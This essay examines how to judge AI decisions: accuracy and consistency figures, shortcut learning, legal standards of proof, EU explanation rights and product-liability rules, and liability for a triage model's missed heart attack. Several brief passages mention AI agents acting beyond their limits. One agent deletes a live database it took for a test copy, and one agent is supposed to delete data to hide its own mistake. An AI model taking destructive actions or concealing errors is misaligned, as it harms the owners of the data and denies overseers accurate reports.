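The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues counted a family of four question versions as passed only if the model got all 16 tries right, four for each version, the average fell to 86%. A single-try score can therefore substantially overstate how consistently a model answers correctly. These figures do not measure reliability in everyday work, because the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

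The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed all 16 tries in about 70% of families, since 0.978 to the power of 16 is 0.70. It passed 92.4%, because it made most of its errors on a few questions that it failed nearly every time. Across all the models, roughly half of the failures to pass a family came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. If a lender's model is wrong about 2% of applicants, asking it to try again can help someone it wrongly rejected when the errors are random, but not when it always gets the same applicants wrong.

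A reviewer can make the group of cases as narrow as possible by running the model on the same context 100 times, but the success rate then no longer measures how well the model used its evidence. The orders_copy database was live, so every rerun that calls it a test copy counts as a failure, even if the evidence strongly favoured that label. The reviewer would just be judging the model by the outcome. A fair group has to include both live databases and test copies whose evidence looks the same, and a developer would probably have to build it on purpose.

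### Right for the wrong reasons

A model can also achieve high accuracy by using clues that have little to do with its task, which researchers call *shortcut learning*. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About a third of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. The networks could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly, so they could score well partly by recognising the hospital. In three of five comparisons, they did significantly worse on images from hospitals they had not trained on. Skin cancer researchers noticed a similar problem with rulers. Doctors tend to measure the spots that worry them, so a model can learn to treat a ruler in a photograph as a sign of cancer.

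If such a network bases a correct pneumonia diagnosis on the hospital, that diagnosis is no better founded than a wrong one made for the same reason. The network's accuracy within that hospital is calculated from both kinds of diagnosis.

Current language models are much more complex than those image classifiers, but they have some of the same faults. Kelly and colleagues had a model judge one failed response for each of 1,492 combinations of question and model, and used the results to estimate the causes of all 5,552 wrong answers. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the tested model had answered the familiar version of a question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed, or had accepted a false premise. These errors resemble those that model B made in clear cases, because the evidence against the answer was in the question. In 42 cases, a model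 worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. The categories are approximate, since a model assigned them and the researchers only spot-checked the results.

About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image. It is harder to say whether these were avoidable, because the image contained the answer but the model may not have been able to extract it.

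Defenders of accuracy can reply that shortcuts show only that developers tested too little. Zech and colleagues discovered the weakness by testing the networks at other hospitals, and a wider test would have produced a more realistic score. This is a good reply, and it applies to language models too. But testers can vary only what they think to vary. Even a rough explanation of the model may be enough to make them suspect that the ruler matters, and they can then remove it from the photograph.

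*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. Suppose an opaque model is right 95% of the time and doctors can't tell when it is wrong. A simpler model is right 92% of the time, but doctors who can follow it catch half of its errors without overruling any correct answers. Together they are right 96% of the time, so in this example a hospital that cared only about accuracy should choose the simpler model.

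### When conditions change

Programs for predicting deaths from pneumonia once rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was accurate because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home instead, many would have been in danger. Even if people should use the prediction only to estimate who would die under the usual care, someone had to know why patients with asthma were surviving to see that this differs from estimating who needs care.

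Véliz and colleagues give an example of a track record that goes out of date. An algorithm learns that people living near a toxic factory are more likely to have severe cancer, so whenever a scan from that area is unclear, it diagnoses severe cancer. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm continues as before.

Overall accuracy might barely change. If the algorithm assesses 10,000 patients a year and starts misdiagnosing 50 people from that area, its accuracy falls by half a percentage point. Measured accuracy may not fall at all, because surgeons will remove some tumours that would never have become dangerous, and nobody will find out that the operations were unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would expose this. They also question the comparison with aspirin, because aspirin works the same way every year, while many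 opaque algorithms change as they take in new information.

Monitoring can catch many of these changes if someone regularly checks a sample of decisions against the truth. It is less useful when the new conditions arise within a single task. Mythos 5, for example, could recognise most signs of a real target when it saw them one at a time, but kept explaining them away during the attack. A developer who tested it on isolated questions would have seen a good score that didn't apply to long tasks.

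### Statistics and the single case

Courts have struggled with a similar problem for much longer. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, and offer no other evidence. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. Yet almost everyone thinks it would be unjust to make him pay. The same reasoning would let the organisers win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who had paid.

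In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a woman in Massachusetts said a bus had forced her car into a parked vehicle at night. She could not identify the bus, but the defendant was the only company licensed to run buses on that street. The court held that this evidence wasn't enough, even if the odds somewhat favoured her.

Model B has the same problem. If 102 of its 200 errors were avoidable, a court relying only on the record would also find fault in the other 98, which nobody could have prevented.

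One explanation for people's discomfort is that the statistics don't depend on what the individual did. The rodeo would have had the same number of unpaid seats if this spectator had bought a ticket and another had not. But a witness who reported seeing him climb the fence would probably not have said so if he had come through the gate. Likewise, model B's past record is the same whether the evidence about the latest database was clear or ambiguous, while the log would differ.

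Critics reply that a court which cares about the truth should accept the more probable conclusion, and that witnesses are often less reliable than statistics. Courts also accept DNA matches, which are probabilistic evidence. But unlike a track record, a DNA sample is a trace of a particular event. The disagreement matters less for AI because a reviewer with a full log has evidence about the decision itself.

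If the log is gone, B's accuracy record may be the only evidence left. A court could then make B's developer pay half of each loss. If the losses are equal and half of the errors were avoidable, the total will be fair, but each payment will be too high or too low.

### What courts and laws ask for

European law gives people a right to more than accuracy in some cases. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the firm that produced her score, told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what the EU's data protection law required the firm to tell her.

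The firm has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could make sense of it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm believes an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

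The court wants her to be able to understand the decision and challenge it, and neither the score's general accuracy nor a list of every calculation would let her do that. A very accurate scoring system may still have her date of birth wrong. An expert appointed by the Austrian court also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers. Other people's results can help someone check a decision if they can compare those results with their own data.

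A lender could answer the court's question about different data by rerunning the application with a higher income and seeing what changes, without reading the model's internal state. With a language model, the answer might be a rate, such as approval in 30 of 100 runs with the applicant's real income and 80 of 100 with the higher one. Describing the principles "actually applied" is harder. A scoring formula sets them out, but someone who describes the principles a language model applied may only be guessing.

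The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions that significantly affect them, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The organisation must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision, but it need not explain the model's internal workings. Neither law is likely to help the owner of orders_copy, because deleting a company's database isn't a decision about a person in the sense these rules require.

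Accuracy and the right to check a decision were separate issues in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district rated teachers with secret software that compared their pupils' test results with predicted ones, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The teachers argued that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use. They also argued that they had no fair way to challenge them.

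The federal judge rejected the argument about unreliability, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods as long as they have some rational purpose. But he allowed the other claim to go to trial, because a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could produce a wrong score and the teachers had no meaningful way to find out. Correcting one teacher's score could also change everyone else's, which made the district reluctant to recalculate any of them. The district settled that October and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could verify them.

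### Justification without explanation

Babic and colleagues propose a middle position, that important decisions need a justification, and that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient to provide one. They distinguish *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John gives blood to find out whether he has a contagious disease, because the blood service will test for it and he can't be bothered to go to his doctor. This explains his action but doesn't justify it, since a test at the doctor's would not have put other people at risk.

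To show that an explanation is not sufficient, they imagine a simple algorithm for allocating donated organs. It weighs all the right medical factors but makes patients slightly less likely to get a fair place if they drive a red sports car. Everyone can understand the algorithm, and understanding it gives them less reason to trust it. To show that an explanation isn't necessary, they imagine Tom, whom an opaque system has placed low in the queue for a kidney. People can ask how much Tom needs the kidney and how likely the transplant is to succeed, then compare him with the patients ahead of him. If his place is defensible on those grounds, he has a justification, even if nobody can say how the system put him there.

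Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal court, which examines a trial judge's stated reasons without trying to work out what really drove the decision. The comparison is weaker for a model that gives no reasons, because someone else has to supply them afterwards. Babic and colleagues accept reasons supplied this way, since a good reason remains good whoever states it. But for ex ante judgment, the reasons have to come from information the model had at the time. If the company had already planned to get rid of orders_copy that week, the deletion might be harmless, but the plan can't justify the decision of an agent that didn't know about it.

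Motives also matter, because a justification can show that an action was acceptable without showing whether the model was trying to do something unacceptable. Babic and colleagues admit that an appeal court would want to know whether the trial judge had taken a bribe. Likewise, an agent might delete a genuine test copy to hide an earlier mistake. Even if the evidence justified the deletion, the developer would urgently need to know why the agent did it.

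Requiring a justification for every decision would be impractical. Babic and colleagues would not ask for one for each trade made by a high-speed trading program, but they think people may have a right to one when a decision allocates something scarce, such as medical care. For decisions between these two extremes, people could request a justification. This would suit most of what software agents do, provided someone has kept the log.

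Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model without understanding it. Reliability mainly helps justify the choice to use the model. A hospital has dose-AI's record when it decides whether to adopt the system. If recent tests on similar patients went well and the remaining risk is acceptable, adopting it can be reasonable even if a patient later receives a wrong dose. But whether that dose was reasonable depends on the information the system had about the patient. If the chart recorded kidney failure and dose-AI didn't account for it, the overdose was an avoidable error, even if the previous 10,000 doses were correct.

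## Which people answer for what the model could have known?

Nobody can sue or imprison a model, so if dose-AI doesn't account for a patient's kidney failure, the people who may have to answer for it are its developer, the hospital that deployed it and the doctor who gave the dose. None of them had the same information as the model. The developer had seen the model's test results, which the doctor probably never saw, but knew nothing about the patient the doctor was treating. A court therefore has to work out separately what each of them could have known.

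### A wrong triage score

Suppose a 52-year-old woman comes to an emergency department at 2 a.m. on 10 June with nausea and jaw pain. A nurse types in her symptoms. A triage model uses them and her health record, which lists a medicine for high blood pressure, to score her risk at 2 out of 10. The nurse sends her to the ordinary queue. Four hours later she collapses from a heart attack that permanently damages her heart.

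Jaw pain and nausea are well-known signs of a heart attack, particularly in women. A careful triage nurse given only the information the model had would have ordered an ECG, so the low score was an avoidable error.

The developer had sold the model to the hospital in January, after tests in which it caught 94% of heart attacks. The figure was only 78% for women under 60, but nobody had calculated it, even though the test data made this easy. On 4 March another hospital reported two younger women whose heart attacks the model had missed. The developer warned its customers on 20 May. At this hospital the warning went to the IT department's inbox, where nobody opened it.

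| Party | What it knew by 10 June | What it could have known | When it could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Two missed heart attacks elsewhere | The 78% figure | Before the sale in January, and again from 4 March |
| Hospital | The 94% figure | The warning in its own inbox | From 20 May |
| Nurse | The low score, the symptoms and how the patient looked | That the symptoms suggested a heart attack | A few minutes at the desk |

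The developer had constructive knowledge of the weakness in January and something close to actual knowledge in March, yet it took eleven weeks to warn anyone. It might reply that only its complaints desk had read the March report. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the code's requirement that providers of general-purpose models define who oversees, owns, monitors and provides assurance about systemic risks. A triage company would probably fall outside the code, but if this one had named someone to own the risk, it would find it harder to argue that the report had never reached the right person.

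The hospital is in much the same position as List and Kuntze, whom the Nuremberg judges held responsible for knowing what was in reports sent to their headquarters. The nurse has a better defence, because she had never heard of the warning and had reason to trust a tool that caught 94% of heart attacks. But she could see that the patient was grey and sweating, which nobody had entered into the tool, so even a score that was reasonable given the model's information might not have excused her.

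### Whose conduct counts?

In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), law professor Ryan Abbott argues that the law discourages safer machines if companies must pay for any defect in them while people doing the same work pay only for carelessness. Once a supplier has shown that its machine is generally safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would judge the machine's accidents by ordinary negligence. The court would examine what the machine did, as it would with a person, and the supplier would pay if that conduct was negligent. The triage patient could win without showing that anyone at the company had been careless. Later negligence proposals examine other things, such as injury rates (Diamantis) and required safeguards (Yao).

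In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should hold the people who design and use AI programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended. In their view, current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so companies could escape those rules by giving the work to software. They also argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce the care a person owes.

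A market manipulation case shows the problem with relying on intent. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, describe the American prosecution of the trader Coscia, whose algorithm placed false orders. The court found that he had the necessary intent, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for this function. If he had asked only for profit and the program had learned to place false orders by itself, the prosecution might well have failed. Under an objective standard, the court could ask whether a careful trader would have noticed what the program was doing and stopped it.

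Other lawyers favour making producers pay for harm caused by defects, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Producers can spread the cost across their customers, and they are usually best placed to reduce errors. Abbott objects that this rule may keep a machine off the market even when it would injure fewer people than the humans it replaced.

These approaches lead to different results when nobody could have foreseen an error, which can happen in two ways. There may have been no sign of a heart attack in the patient's case, because she complained only of a sprained wrist. Or her jaw pain may have been in the context, but the rare name of one of her medicines happened to lower the score, and no test known at the time would have revealed this fault.

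| Approach | No sign of a heart attack | Clear signs, but a fault nobody could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott: judge the machine's conduct | Nobody pays | The supplier pays |
| Ayres and Balkin: judge the people's care | Nobody pays | Nobody pays if everyone took reasonable care |
| Liability for defects without fault | Probably nobody pays, because there was no defect | The producer pays, unless the law excuses undiscoverable defects |

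The middle row is less certain than it looks. A hospital normally answers for a nurse who overlooks clear signs. If using a model doesn't reduce the care a hospital owes, a court might also hold it responsible when the model overlooks them, even if the fault was unforeseeable. Ayres and Balkin's approach would then be close to Abbott's, except that the hospital would pay instead of the supplier.

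### The European rules

EU countries are due to apply new rules on liability without fault from 9 December 2026. These rules, set out in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly define software as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer or from the maker of a defective component, which could be a language model inside the triage system. The hospital is not liable under these rules for merely using the system, but would count as a manufacturer if it had built the system for itself. National negligence law still applies to the hospital and the nurse, but their mistakes would not reduce what the developer owes the patient.

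A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody can expect a triage system to catch every heart attack, so a wrong score doesn't automatically make the system defective. The court has to consider all the circumstances, including when the product left the manufacturer's control. It can't call a product defective merely because a better version came out later, which guards against one common form of hindsight.

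The patient would first have to make her claim plausible, perhaps with her medical records and a cardiologist's opinion. The court would then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate, and could protect trade secrets. It could also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand, so the model's weights alone would not be enough.

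Normally the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if she shows that they are likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. Her expert could run the model on 200 realistic heart attack cases and find that it catches 94 of 100 in other patients but only 78 of 100 in women under 60. That would be good evidence of a defect without anyone having to read the model's internal state. The developer could still rebut the presumption.

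This helps patients more in some countries than in others. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so it is a real concession to accept that a defect is likely. In Ireland a claimant already wins if her case is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little.

The developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". This adds an ex ante test to liability without fault, but the test concerns what science could reveal, regardless of what the developer knew. A developer might argue that nobody could discover a defect in a model that nobody can read. That argument fails for the 78% figure, because ordinary testing would have revealed it, but it is much stronger for the medicine name.

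Even then the defence may not last. It depends on what could be known both at the time of sale and while the manufacturer controls the product, which includes any time it can still send out updates. Suppose a developer sold a system in January and researchers published a way to find such faults in April. If the developer had not used that method by June, it would probably struggle to rely on what was unknown in January.

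The directive would not help the company that owned the deleted database orders_copy. It covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss suffered by natural persons, and it excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear any losses its agent causes.

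### Fifteen countries and counting

A directive has to become national law before an injured person can use it against a company. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers who write mainly for the defence side, reported in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed their laws and that twelve more countries had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

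The national versions differ in ways that could decide the triage case. As Lanphear and colleagues explain, countries may drop the defence for undiscoverable defects under certain conditions, and Finland will continue to exclude it. If the medicine name caused the low score, a patient in Finland might win where a patient in Germany would lose. Finland and Sweden have also removed the word "excessive" from their proposals, so ordinary difficulties might be enough for the presumption. It is unclear whether the directive allows this.

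The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The triage system went on sale in January, so the patient would have to use the old rules. Courts may have to decide whether a large update turns an old system into a new product.

The directive also fits the 2026 Claude incidents badly, because they happened during tests. A developer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service, which could defeat a claim over an unreleased research model. Incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate over who should answer for harm before commercial release, reports Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

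In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, that would have made some fault-based claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. One Green member wanted the rules to cover testing and development. Centre-right members answered that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies, and an injured person still needs another law to get compensation.

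### A commander and an unread image

War is a harder case, because a commander may have only minutes to decide whether to trust a recommendation. Kwik and Van Engers explain that the law of war requires attackers to consider all relevant information, including the characteristics of their weapons. Their article excludes software that only gives advice, but a commander who follows such advice has the same duty because she still decides whether to attack.

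Suppose a system recommends striking a house as an enemy command post, with 93% confidence. It has processed 40,000 drone images that day, and one of them, taken 90 minutes earlier, shows children going into the house. The recommendation doesn't mention the image, and the commander orders the strike. The honest-belief test in Rendulic's case would excuse her. Under the modern standard, it matters whether the image was reasonably available to her.

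If she could have called up the 30 latest images of the house, checking them at ten seconds each would have taken five minutes. With twenty minutes to decide, she could have found the image, and it should count against her. With only one minute, she would have seen six of the 30. If the model alone had access to the images, she could not have found it. She also should not be responsible for anything the model registered only in its internal state, which nobody at a military headquarters can read.

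A reviewer should ask what a reasonable search would have turned up in the time she had. It would be unfair to treat all 40,000 images as available just because her side's computers held them, because with hindsight investigators could probably find such an image after most failed strikes.

But the commander did know that the system was 93% confident. If that figure is accurate, about seven in every 100 such recommendations are wrong, so she can't call an error unforeseeable. She also had to consider how many civilians might be nearby and whether she could wait for another source. If she didn't know how accurate the confidence figures were, she had less reason to rely on them.

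Responsibility for the unread image may lie mostly with whoever approved a system that could not show it to her. Kwik and Van Engers think it unrealistic to expect commanders to analyse a model when lives are at stake. They want developers and military reviewers to find the model's weaknesses beforehand and give commanders simple rules about when not to use it. They cite a Patriot missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war. One of the main causes was that its operators didn't know its weaknesses, because too little effort had gone into finding them during design.

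Kwik and Van Engers suggest that a state could not lawfully use a fully opaque weapon. That seems too strong for a system that people have tested thoroughly in the conditions where they use it, and Kwik and Van Engers themselves accept that the law doesn't demand perfect accuracy. Their argument is stronger against a system that encounters conditions nobody tested it in.

### Does ignorance pay?

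If people answer only for what they knew, they have a reason to buy systems they don't understand. Kwik and Van Engers warn that opacity could "shield users and designers by maintaining their ignorance". The danger is greatest in criminal law. They note that the International Criminal Court requires a defendant to have known that the violation would occur in the ordinary course of events. Even a looser test, which requires only that the user knew of a risk and accepted it, can't be met if the user has no idea what the system might do. Many writers reject liability without fault in war, so it is unlikely to cover these cases.

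Ignorance is a much weaker defence where constructive knowledge is enough. The triage developer can't excuse itself by saying it never calculated the figure for younger women. But the patient still needs evidence, and a company that kept no records may win because nobody can prove what was in the model's context.

The EU directive only partly solves this. A court can order a company to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes a log that never existed. If the patient faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect, the court might still presume one, but she has to show that a defect is likely. She might also argue that the company broke a mandatory safety rule by not keeping the log, if a logging duty applied and the court accepted that the duty was meant to prevent this kind of harm. The withdrawn AI liability directive would have let courts order companies to preserve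 evidence and presume a breach of duty if they disobeyed, but such an order would also have come too late for a log that nobody kept.

Courts could instead presume that whoever failed to keep a record was at fault. Suppose each incident costs a patient €500,000 and the company is at fault in 40% of incidents. With complete logs, the company pays an average of €200,000 per incident. Without logs, patients manage to prove fault in only 5% of incidents, so the average falls to €25,000 and the company saves €175,000 per incident by keeping no records. If courts presume fault when the log is missing, and the company can disprove it in 20% of incidents, it pays an average of €400,000, twice what it would pay with logs.

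This presumption is crude, because a company that loses a log will often pay for harm it did not cause. A narrower presumption would fit ex ante judgment better. If the triage log is missing, the court could presume that the jaw pain was in the model's context and then ask whether a score of 2 was reasonable on that information. The company would not benefit from the missing log but could still defend the decision.

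The presumption should also apply only to a party that could have kept the record. If the hospital ran the system on its own computers and deleted the inputs, it would be unfair to hold that against the developer. Under the directive, a patient must sue within three years of when she learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and generally within ten years of when the product went on the market. But the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is only six months. A company that deleted its logs after seven months may have obeyed the law, so a court should hesitate to treat the deletion as suspicious unless the company already knew of the incident.

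A presumption alone will not stop a manager from destroying a log that the manager has read and knows proves fault. Keeping the log costs the company €500,000. Destroying it costs €400,000 on average under the broad presumption, because the company still has a 20% chance of winning. Even a presumption that nobody could rebut would only make the two costs equal. Deliberate destruction therefore needs a separate penalty, large enough to deter managers even after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out.
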